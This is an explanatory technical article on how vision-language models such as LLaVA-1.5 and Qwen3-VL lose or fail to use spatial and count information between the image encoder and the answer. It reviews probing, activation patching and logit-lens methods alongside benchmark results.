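# Where vision-language models lose spatial and count information between image encoder and language model

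## What happens to an image between the vision encoder and the answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and answers in text. Most VLMs consist of three networks in a row. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), a small connector converts those vectors into the input format of a language model, and the language model produces the answer.

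A VLM can describe a street scene fluently and still put the bicycle on the wrong side of the car, or count six chairs where there are eight. Any of its three networks could cause the error, and the fix depends on which one does. A better vision encoder won't help much if the language model already receives the right positions but doesn't use them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

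VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

The vision encoder ψ and the connector CONN process the image x, and φ turns the question σ into vectors. FLAT joins the two results into one sequence, and the language model LM predicts the next word from it.

### One image, one question

Suppose an image shows a black square with three red dots and a blue dot to its left and two more red dots to its right. The question is "How many red dots are left of the square?", and the right answer is three. LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient model to follow because its design is simple and anyone can download and inspect its weights. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

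LLaVA-1.5 first scales the image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers. The encoder maps each patch to a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a position code that marks where the patch lies in the grid.

The vectors then pass through the encoder's layers, where they exchange information by attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from every vector and combines them as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*). The better one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more of the other patch's value is added to the first patch's vector. Every patch can draw on every other, so the vector for a patch on the edge of the square may also hold information about the dots. The encoder's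 output has the shape 576 × 1,024.

LLaVA's connector widens each of these vectors to 4,096 numbers, the width of its language model, producing 576 visual tokens. The question becomes a dozen or so text tokens of the same width. The model puts the visual tokens in a single sequence, row by row, and appends the question. For a question of N tokens, the language model therefore receives (576 + N) × 4,096 numbers.

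Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* that most VLMs flatten the image into a sequence of tokens and number them with a one-dimensional position code. In a grid 24 patches wide, horizontal neighbors are then one step apart, while vertical neighbors are 24 steps apart. Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses separate parts of its position code for height and width. But flattening is unlikely to be the only cause of spatial errors, because when Alam and colleagues added a two-dimensional code to LLaVA, some spatial scores rose and others fell.

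The language model also uses attention, but each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Since the image normally comes first, the visual tokens cannot draw on the question, and their vectors are the same whether the user asks for the number of red dots or the colour of the square. Picking out the dots that are both red and on the left therefore has to happen at the text tokens, using information from the visual ones. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that the visual vectors improved on three perception tasks when some text came before the image.

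After the last layer, the model predicts the answer from only the vector at the last position of the sequence. The output layer turns that vector's 4,096 numbers into a score for each of about 32,000 words and word pieces, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "three" scores highest, the model answers correctly.

### Connectors, and designs with a second route

Connectors differ mainly in how many visual tokens they deliver. A two-layer MLP (two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them) converts each patch vector separately and keeps every patch. A merger joins four neighbouring patches into one token. A resampler uses attention to condense the whole grid into a fixed number of vectors. Li and colleagues list the shapes for a model of each type:

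| Model | Connector | Encoder output | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | two-layer MLP | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | merger | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 |
| Idefics2 | resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 |

In total, LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it receives, Qwen2.5-VL's about 70% as many and Idefics2's about 40%. These ratios do not determine whether detail is lost, since a smaller output can still keep everything that matters and a larger one can scramble it. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists a patch size of 16 pixels for Qwen3-VL-2B, so after merging, each visual token covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, which can contain several small dots.

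Some models pass image information to the language model at more than one point. In cross-attention models such as Llama 3.2, the image vectors never join the text sequence, and the language model reads them through cross-attention. Qwen3-VL uses a merger to deliver visual tokens in the usual way, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes extra mergers that take features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and add them to the visual tokens in the first three language-model layers. The Qwen team adapted this from DeepStack, an earlier design that feeds in a higher-resolution view of the image instead of intermediate encoder features.

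The second route makes a bottleneck harder to locate, because a detail missing from the encoder's final output could still arrive from an earlier layer. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and sent the altered version through only one route. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers about the object changed when only the later entries carried the new colour, against 5% when only the main entry did. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, by contrast, the main entry changed 65–74% of the answers and the later entries changed none. Setting the later entries to zero in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its score on questions about object attributes by only 0.3 points. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that the same design sped up training but brought no meaningful gain on benchmarks. Treating Qwen3-VL as a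 serial pipeline is a fair approximation for colour, at least, but Du and colleagues did not run the photograph test on left and right or on counts.

### Position, relation and count

The question about the dots needs three kinds of information, which make different demands on the network.

A single token can encode the position of one object if its vector includes the row and column of its patch as well as what the patch shows.

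A spatial relation such as "left of" compares two positions, so no single patch contains it. The network has to combine information from both positions and keep track of which object is at each, because "the dot is left of the square" and "the square is left of the dot" involve the same two positions.

A count is a total over all tokens. The network has to determine which tokens belong to matching objects, without counting an object twice when it straddles two patches or merging two objects that share a patch. Small errors add up, so a method that works for four objects can fail for forty.

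Some experimental evidence supports treating counts and spatial relations separately. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write down the coordinates of objects while it reasoned and compared it with a version that reasoned in words alone. After supervised training, the coordinates raised accuracy on the counting benchmark CountQA from 29.1% to 32.7%, but they brought no significant gain on any of six spatial benchmarks. Yan and colleagues suggest that words are enough to refer to "the cup" and "the plate", but not to one particular apple among thirty identical ones.

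### What "lost" can mean

Papers on VLMs often describe spatial information as "lost" on the way to the answer. This description covers at least four problems that need different fixes.

A fact is **absent** when the vectors at some stage do not contain it. If two images with different numbers of dots produce identical visual tokens, the language model must give the same answer for both, however capable it is.

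A fact about the image can be **present but not linearly readable**. A linear probe, a small classifier that can only take a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, fails to recover it, although a more flexible classifier would succeed. Li and colleagues warn that a connector can cause this by entangling features that were distinct before. The language model may still recover the fact, since its layers are non-linear.

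The positions of the dots can be read from the visual tokens, but attention does not carry them to the last token, where the model forms its answer. Timing can matter. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that the visual vectors became more useful for outlining objects up to about layer 15 and then deteriorated steeply. Information that has not reached the text tokens by then is harder to retrieve.

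A model can answer "two" even when its last vector contains evidence for "three", because the vector contains stronger evidence for "two", perhaps from a habit learned in training, and the output layer picks the highest score. Du and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by feeding Qwen3-VL-32B one stripe orientation through its main entry and a conflicting one through its later entries. The signal from the later entries was present throughout, but it decided 20% of the answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred.

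A vision-language model can answer wrongly because it lacks the visual evidence, which is a representation failure, or because it has the evidence but the evidence does not determine the answer, which is a use failure. Telling them apart requires access to the model's internals, either through probes or through patching, which means swapping vectors between two runs to see whether the answer changes. Even then, the result can be ambiguous. In 33.3% of the art-style questions in the benchmark BLINK, Liu, Kamath and colleagues found the correct information inside the language model but not in its output. The information was therefore present, but it may have either failed to reach the point where the model produces its answer or been overridden there by other information.

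### How often late-2026 models get it wrong

The strongest closed models now make few mistakes on plain spatial relations. In the BLINK results in *Space-X* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon answers 94.4% of the spatial-relation questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 90.9%. Counting scores are lower, at 92.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, 79.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 67.5% for GPT-6 Sol. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon scores 96.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 85.2% on hard questions about which shape hides another. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 92.8% on relative position but only 27.4% on distance.

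Open-weight models do much worse on some of the same skills. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a photograph, describes a movement of one object and asks about the resulting scene. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) asks for exact counts in photographs of 8 to 80 objects.

| Task (accuracy in %) | Best model tested | Best open-weight model tested | Humans |
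|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right after the move (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, 95.0 | Gemma-4-31B, 64.1 | 86.7 |
| Counting after the move (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, 82.3 | Qwen3-VL-32B, 43.5 | 63.5 |
| Exact count, 8–80 objects (Jia and colleagues) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 52.0 | Qwen3-VL-32B, 25.0 | – |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that many internal studies examine, scores 52.2% on left and right, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the error comes from having to predict the result of the move, since the model's overall accuracy on these photographs is 13 points higher when it is shown the result.

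Models also differ widely in how many dots they can count reliably. Jia and colleagues measured the largest number of dots up to which each model gives the exact count at least 80% of the time, and found it was 3 for Grok 4.20, 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The best models still do poorly on harder tests. In *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), mirrors and glass make one object appear several times. The best of 40 models scores 36.5, GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8, and people score 97.1. On Yan and colleagues' benchmark of objects that words cannot single out, GPT-6 Astra scores 68.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 15.5%. Progress is uneven rather than slow, however. On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, where models draw floor plans from about twenty photographs of an apartment, Gemini 4 Carbon has tied the human score.

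Closed models may struggle with spatial questions largely because they have trouble extracting positions from the image. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answers 94.3% of questions about three-dimensional relations when the picture's two-dimensional layout suggests the right answer, but only 78.3% when it suggests the wrong one. Given the objects' ground coordinates as text and no image, it answers 95.5% correctly overall, so it can compare positions well enough once it has them.

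Nearly all the evidence on where vision-language models lose positions and counts comes from open-weight models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. A closed model that scores forty points higher may not have the same faults, and nobody outside the company that built it can check whether the vision encoder or the language model is responsible for its errors.

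## How can one tell at which stage information is lost?

With open weights, researchers can record and overwrite the vectors at every point between the image and the answer. Probing and the logit lens test which facts the vectors contain. Activation patching, token masking and component swaps change part of the computation to measure the effect on the answer. The two kinds of evidence sometimes disagree, so a claim that a VLM loses counts or positions at a certain stage is much stronger when both support it.

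### Probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the encoder's output contains the number of red dots left of the square. The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay the same throughout.
2. Run images with known answers through the model and save the vectors at one stage, here the 576 vectors that leave the encoder.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the answer from the saved vectors. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is a vector, W has one row of weights for each possible answer and b adds a constant to each score.
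4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on images outside the training set.

The researcher repeats this at the connector's output and at each layer of the language model, then compares the accuracies.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares linear probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. A probe should not disturb what it measures, so no training signal passes from it back into the model. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a false minimum. A low score therefore reflects the vectors or a shortage of training images, not an unlucky training run.

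In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested three VLMs on scatter plots in which every point had its own combination of shape and colour. For each layer of each model, they trained 16 probes, one per combination, to predict the point's coordinates, using 1,200 images for training and 400 for testing. The probes predicted the coordinates with 100% accuracy in all three vision encoders. Accuracy was lower in the language models, and in LLaVA-OneVision it dropped sharply and did not recover. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is the hand-off between the vision encoder and the language model. Whether a drop in probe accuracy supports that conclusion depends on how the probe works and what the drop means.

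### Choices that change the result

Two linear probes can give different results on the same vector. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight VLMs on images of one to nine objects and probed the vector of the last text token, from which the model produces its answer. One probe computed a single weighted sum and rounded it to the nearest count. It did not recover the count reliably, especially in later layers. The other had a separate row of weights for each of the nine counts, and its F1 score (which penalises both missed and false identifications) exceeded 80%. The first probe works only if the counts lie in order along one line through the vector space, while the second needs only a separate direction for each count. A study may therefore report that a count is "not linearly decodable" because it used the stricter probe.

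A second choice is how to handle the many vectors that represent one image. LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens contain about 2.4 million numbers per image, and a probe on all of them would need a very large training set, so researchers either average the vectors or probe them one at a time. Averaging retains evidence that many tokens share, but it blurs the link between each object and its location. Probing a single token preserves location, but the probe can use only the information that attention has brought to that token.

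Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, probed Qwen3-VL-8B token by token on simple diagrams of five labelled nodes with arrows between them. In the encoder, the colour or shape of a node was readable mainly from patches near that node. The number of nodes or arrows was readable from almost every patch in the later layers, including empty background, so probing only the patches on objects would have missed how widely the count is spread. To compare layers, Yoshida and colleagues used the best-scoring position in each. The best of many positions will beat chance slightly by luck, so scores just above the threshold are weak evidence.

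Probing results also depend on which stage is probed. In Qwen3-VL's encoder, probes for the direction of the arrow between two named nodes stayed near chance. In the language model, their accuracy rose sharply at the question tokens that named the two nodes. Probing only the encoder might have led to the conclusion that the model never represents the direction. The model's answers would have supported that conclusion, since it got 53.9% of the direction questions right, against 50% for guessing.

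At the answer position, the vector contains the model's own answer as well as evidence from the image. El-Shangiti and colleagues separated the two by training one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the count the model was about to give. The probes for the true count plateaued in earlier layers, while those for the model's answer peaked near the end. The researchers take this as a sign that the models encode the correct count well before they form an answer.

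Comparisons between a probe and the model's answers also tend to favour the probe. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B could transcribe a grid, and trained a small readout network on the frozen encoder vectors from before the merging step. The models' written answers became much less accurate as the grids grew. The readout stayed accurate on much larger grids, and at 64 × 64 cells it was still well above the 33% expected from guessing. The encoder's output clearly contained much of the grid. But the readout was trained on this task, while the models had only a prompt, so the difference in training may account for part of the gap.

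### Controls

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, using 45 labels. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. These labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

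| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large MLP (a network with one hidden layer) could have got most of its score by memorising. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether a probe relied on spurious features.

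Selectivity can also change how stages compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word and look up its label. Similarly, a small difference in probe accuracy between a VLM's encoder and its language model may come from how easily the probe can memorise at each stage.

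Selectivity depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, so it is better suited to comparing probes on the same vectors than to ranking stages. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on vectors from a random model, and accuracy fell substantially. It should have stayed the same if control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorise.

A simpler control shuffles the labels among the images. The probe's accuracy on new images should then fall to chance, and if it does not, the training and test sets probably share near-identical pictures. Shuffling does not catch shortcuts. In the diagram study, Yoshida and colleagues first got near-perfect accuracy on some patches because the probe output a colour present in the patch, whether or not the right node was there. They fixed this by adding diagrams without the target node, for which the correct output was "does not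 exist". *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of text models, also compared the probe with the strongest classifier found that used only surface differences. For counting, a suitable comparison would be a classifier that measures only how much of the image is not background, because the covered area grows with the count when all objects have the same size, as in the synthetic images of El-Shangiti and colleagues.

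A last group of controls tests the probe on new kinds of cases. Tartaglini and colleagues trained on 48 of the 64 positions in the scatter plots' 8 × 8 grid and tested on the other 16, so the probe had seen each horizontal and each vertical coordinate but never that combination. Yoshida and colleagues trained on random layouts and tested on fixed ones that the probe had not seen. The equivalent for counting is to train on small numbers and test on larger ones. This requires a probe that outputs a quantity, because a probe with one row of weights per count cannot predict a count that was missing from its training set.

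### Information can only fall, but readability can rise

In a serial model, each stage computes its output only from the output of the stage before. If X is the image, Y the encoder's output and Z the connector's output, they form a chain X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The same holds for any single fact about the image. Whether the dot is on the left or the right is worth at most one bit, and if the encoder discards that bit, the connector and the language model cannot restore it. They can only guess it from other clues, such as the fact that cups usually stand on tables. In a model with extra routes, such as Qwen3-VL, Y has to include everything that leaves the encoder, including the features from its intermediate levels.

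Probe accuracy, however, often rises with depth. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because mutual information covers everything an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, whereas a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of a layer's activations.

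A layer can lose information while making a linear probe more accurate. For example, let a be −1 if a red dot is in the left half of the image and +1 if it is in the right half, and let b be the same for a blue dot. Suppose the probe must tell whether the dots are on the same side. They are for (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and they are not for (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Both groups have the average (0, 0), so every weighted sum of a and b gives them the same average score, and no threshold can separate them. The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right. If the next layer outputs only the product a × b, which is +1 for dots on the same side and −1 otherwise, a linear probe on that product is always right, even though the layer has discarded one of the two bits it received.

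*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a general measure called "V-information", which is the information that an observer with limited computing ability can use. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation. A linear probe roughly measures this quantity for a linear observer.

The example also works in reverse. A layer that receives a and a × b and outputs a and b loses nothing, because multiplying the outputs gives back a × b. Yet the accuracy of a linear probe for "same side" falls from 100% to 75%. The sharp drop that Tartaglini and colleagues found in LLaVA-OneVision could be a real loss or a similar change of form. They suggest that the language models process the coordinates non-linearly. The drop shows that the coordinates became harder to read, but finding out whether they were lost would take a more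 flexible probe with a control task.

A successful probe is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a well-controlled probe reads a fact from layer 20, every earlier stage on the route must have contained it, even where linear probes failed. For example, arrow directions in Qwen3-VL were readable from the question tokens and could only have come from the image, so the encoder's output must have contained them, either in a non-linear form or spread over several patches. A failed probe shows only that that kind of probe could not read the fact at that point. This asymmetry also lets researchers bound the share of errors that are use failures.

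### Activation patching

A probe may recover a property that plays no part in the model's own task, as the survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers intervene in the model.

Activation patching needs two similar inputs with different answers. In the clean image, three red dots are to the left of the square. In the corrupted image one of them is missing, so the correct answer is two. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

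1. Run the model on the clean image and save its vectors.
2. Run it on the corrupted image and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted image again, but at one layer overwrite the vectors of chosen tokens with the saved ones. Then let the model finish.

If the third run produces "three", the overwritten vectors carried enough information about the missing dot to change the answer.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score of "three" minus the score of "two" before the softmax. The normalised effect is

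(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap.

Other measures give different results for the same three runs. The table below assumes that "two" and "three" are the only words with non-negligible probability.

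| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +4 | −2 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "three" | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Model answers "three" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because the contributions of a model's parts roughly add up on that scale. A yes-or-no measure gives all the credit to whichever part happens to push the answer over the threshold and none to the others. But a patch that only breaks the computation, so that "two" and "three" end up with equal scores, has a logit difference of 0 and an effect of (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33, so it looks useful even though it carries no information about three dots. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score.

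The direction of the patch determines what it can show. Copying clean vectors into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those vectors are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted vectors into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean vectors were necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the answer depends on two groups of tokens together, restoring only one group does not recover it, but corrupting either one breaks it. If both groups hold a copy of the same count, restoring either one is enough, but corrupting only one does not change the answer because the model can still use the other.

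The second case occurs in some language models, which contain backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the missing contribution. When patching leaves the output unchanged, the patched vectors may be half of a pair or one of two copies, so *PatchLens* (2026) is too simple in stating that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

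Tartaglini and colleagues found a mixture of this kind in the vision encoders. At the first layer, swapping only the vectors of the tokens with data points changed the answer every time. In deeper layers, swapping these vectors changed the answer less often, and swapping those of all the other tokens did not make up the difference. Swapping the whole layer changed the answer more often than swapping either group alone, so the answers depended on both groups.

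A successful patch does not show where the model computes something. A vector from layer 20 of the clean run already reflects the computation in layers 1 to 19, so restoring it can fix the answer even if the decisive step took place in layer 5.

The choice of corrupted image matters just as much, because patching finds only what differs between the two inputs. Removing a dot changes the number of dots on the left, the total and the covered area at once. Moving the dot to the other side of the square leaves the total at five and isolates the spatial part of the question. Other experiments keep the image unchanged and edit the tokens' position codes. Researchers can also corrupt an input with random noise, but the results can be misleading. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping one landmark for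 another. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use.

Patching one token at one layer takes one run of the model, so testing every visual token in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B would take 18,432 runs for a single pair of images. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two runs and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each vector by the gradient of the measure. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared these estimates with the results of actual patching in two models that control robots, and found them close for GR00T N1.7 but unreliable for π0.5.

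Steering combines a probe with an intervention. El-Shangiti and colleagues used the weights of a count probe to compute the direction from the model's answer towards the true count, then shifted the last token's vector in that direction. In InternVL2-1B, this raised accuracy on one set of images from about 27% to 46%, while shifting it in a random direction did not help. The probe had therefore found a direction that influences the answer. But the researchers used the true count to choose the direction, so the gain does not show that the model already had the right count.

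### Logit lens, token masking and component swaps

The logit lens is a way to read a language model's intermediate layers without training a probe. The researcher takes the last token's vector at some layer, applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to it, and sees which words score highest. Those words approximate what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used it in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* on ten VLMs, with images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. At each layer they compared the score of "blue", which matches the image, with that of "yellow", which matches prior knowledge. On average, the image's colour took the lead 36% to 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

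The logit lens finds only information in a form the output layer can turn into words, so it can miss a count that a probe would find. It also does not work directly on the encoder, whose vectors have a different width and do not stand for words. Its results depend on how each word is written, including capitals and leading spaces. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the best score among six ways of writing each colour, which improved the correct colour's average rank among all words from 170 to 2.8 for BLIP-2.

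Token masking removes information instead of replacing it. Starting at a chosen layer, researchers block the text tokens from drawing on certain visual tokens, or overwrite those visual tokens with zeros or an average vector. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need those visual tokens from that layer on. By starting the mask at later and later layers, researchers can estimate when the text tokens have collected what they need. Du and colleagues used a simple form of this method, setting Qwen3-VL's later image entries to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly better than zeros, because a vector of zeros has no special meaning for the model. They generally recommend patching over both, since it changes one fact and keeps the rest of the input normal.

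Swapping components helps explain the effect of fine-tuning. Tartaglini and colleagues trained three VLMs on up to 100,000 scatter-plot examples, which raised accuracy by 18.5 to 23.5 points. The scores alone do not show whether the encoder, the connector or the language model improved. One can test this by combining parts from the checkpoints (saved weights) before and after training, for instance the old encoder with the new connector and language model. If this hybrid keeps the gain, the old encoder already supplied all the information the gain required.

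Two versions of three networks can be combined into six hybrids that mix old and new. A hybrid that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds, because networks that train together adapt to each other. For example, a new encoder may represent positions more accurately, but in a form that the old connector cannot pass on.

### A count that is readable but unused

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied probing and patching to the same network and got opposite results. The network was a 12-layer vision transformer, fine-tuned to count one to ten black shapes on an empty background until it made no errors. Some shapes filled one patch and others three, so the covered area did not determine the count. The network is a classifier without a language model, and its prediction comes from a CLS token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole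 image.

The patching experiment used a clean image with two objects, A and B, and a corrupted image with only A. In the middle layers, copying A's vector from the clean run into the corrupted run switched the prediction from one to two, and copying it in the other direction switched the prediction from two to one. Since A is in the same place in both images, its vector evidently held information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes recovered the count from such tokens only poorly in these layers.

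In the final layers the pattern reversed. Probes read the count from the object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching these tokens no longer changed the prediction. Similarly, probe accuracy for the CLS token was above 90% by the middle layers, but patching it changed the prediction only in the last layers. Huang and Chang found the same patterns across 20 pairs of images.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the probes had to tell ten counts apart, while the patch only had to move the prediction from one to two. A rough signal of "more objects" is enough for that. Further experiments fit this explanation. When the clean image had three objects and the corrupted image had one, patching the shared object moved the prediction to two but never to three.

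The final object tokens are inactive partly because of the network's design. After the last exchange of information between tokens, the prediction depends only on the CLS token, so the other tokens cannot affect it. LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch vectors on to its connector, so the same tokens could matter a great deal there. The general finding does transfer to VLMs, namely that high probe accuracy at some location does not show that the model uses the information at that location.

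### Which tokens to patch

The other warning is about patching itself. In text-only language models, researchers often patch only the last token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this on VLMs with the images of oddly coloured objects. They saved the vectors from a run on a normal image, such as a yellow banana, and copied them into the run on the blue banana, at a layer they had chosen with the logit lens. They tested nine models on 100 colour images each and counted how often the answer switched from the colour in the image to the usual colour.

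| Patched tokens | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

Most of the effect of patching this layer came from the visual tokens. Patching them alone had almost the same effect as patching everything in the LLaVA models, 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL 7B, and the full effect in the three largest models. Someone who had patched only the last token or only the question would have concluded that this layer plays no part in the answer.

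The 60–84% figure mostly measures how often a model names the usual colour for the normal image after naming the unusual one for the altered image. Once every vector at a layer comes from the yellow-banana run, the later layers have no information from the blue banana, so the next word must be the one the model would give for a yellow banana. The comparison between groups of tokens is more useful, but it holds only for the chosen layer. At the last layer, patching the last token alone must change the answer, because the output layer reads only that token. At an earlier layer, patching the text tokens may have no effect because later layers can still read "blue" from the visual tokens.

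The same study also shows that a probe may reveal little about individual errors. Probes could identify the altered colour at a layer only a tenth of the way into the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, their average confidence in the correct colour was 0.653 on images that the model got right and 0.650 on those it got wrong. Across the seven smaller models, the gap between the two colours' final scores was closely related to how often a model followed the image (a rank correlation of 0.847), while the strength of the encoding was not. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but fail to act on it. Their patching experiments covered only colour, where the competing answer comes from strong prior knowledge. Models have no comparable prior for the number of dots on a white background, so errors in counts and positions need their own experiments.

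## How much about layout and number does the vision encoder hold?

Early work attributed much of VLMs' visual error to the vision encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called MMVP from pairs of images that people easily tell apart but that CLIP maps to almost the same vector.

CLIP's training makes it plausible that its image encoder holds little information about layout and number. The network condenses each image into one vector, and training moves that vector towards the vector of the image's own caption and away from those of other captions. The caption "a dog and a bicycle in a park" fits the picture wherever the dog stands, so CLIP can ignore left and right with little effect on its training loss. Most captions also leave out exact numbers.

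But MMVP does not establish how much layout and count information the encoder holds, because two images with similar summary vectors can still have different patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5 discards CLIP's summary vector and passes on the 576 patch vectors, so a test of the information available to a VLM has to use the patch vectors.

### Copying a grid of colours

In the *Grid2Matrix* test, each image is 512 × 512 pixels, divided into an N × N grid of cells with random solid colours. The prompt assigns a number to each colour (white 0, red 1, blue 2), and the model has to write out the grid as a matrix of these numbers. The task needs no knowledge of the world, and the colour of one cell doesn't help in guessing the next. With three colours, guessing gets 33% of the cells right.

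The table compares the written answers of two open-weight models with the probe on their frozen encoders.

| Readout | Grid | Qwen3-VL-8B (% of cells) | InternVL3.5-8B (% of cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 4 × 4 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Written answer | 6 × 6 | 71.2 | 98.1 |
| Written answer | 9 × 9 | 40.0 | 64.8 |
| Written answer | 12 × 12 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| Encoder probe | 20 × 20 | 99.9 | 100 |
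| Encoder probe | 32 × 32 | 100 | 100 |
| Encoder probe | 48 × 48 | 72.3 | 98.8 |
| Encoder probe | 64 × 64 | 54.8 | 69.3 |

At 144 cells, both models' written answers are little better than guesses, although the probes read 1,024 cells essentially without error. Two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, copied 12 × 12 grids almost perfectly but fell to 64% and 84%, respectively, at 20 × 20.

This result may depend partly on the probe itself. The probe arranges the encoder's vectors as a 32 × 32 map, resizes the map to N × N by interpolation and applies the same small classifier at every position. *Grid2Matrix* calls this equivalent to a linear classifier, but the classifier has a hidden layer of 512 units, so it can also read some non-linear features. The colours are random and the researchers tested on 10,000 new grids, so the probe could not rely on memorised grids and had to read each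 cell's colour from the vectors.

Besides its training on the task (about eight million labelled cells at 32 × 32), the probe gets help with location that the language model lacks. The resizing step matches each cell to the right vector, so the probe does not have to locate row 7, column 20. The 100% score therefore shows that each patch vector contains the colour of its own patch, but not that it records where the patch lies, since the order of the vectors supplies that. Probes that predict a token's own row and column test separately whether the vector records position.

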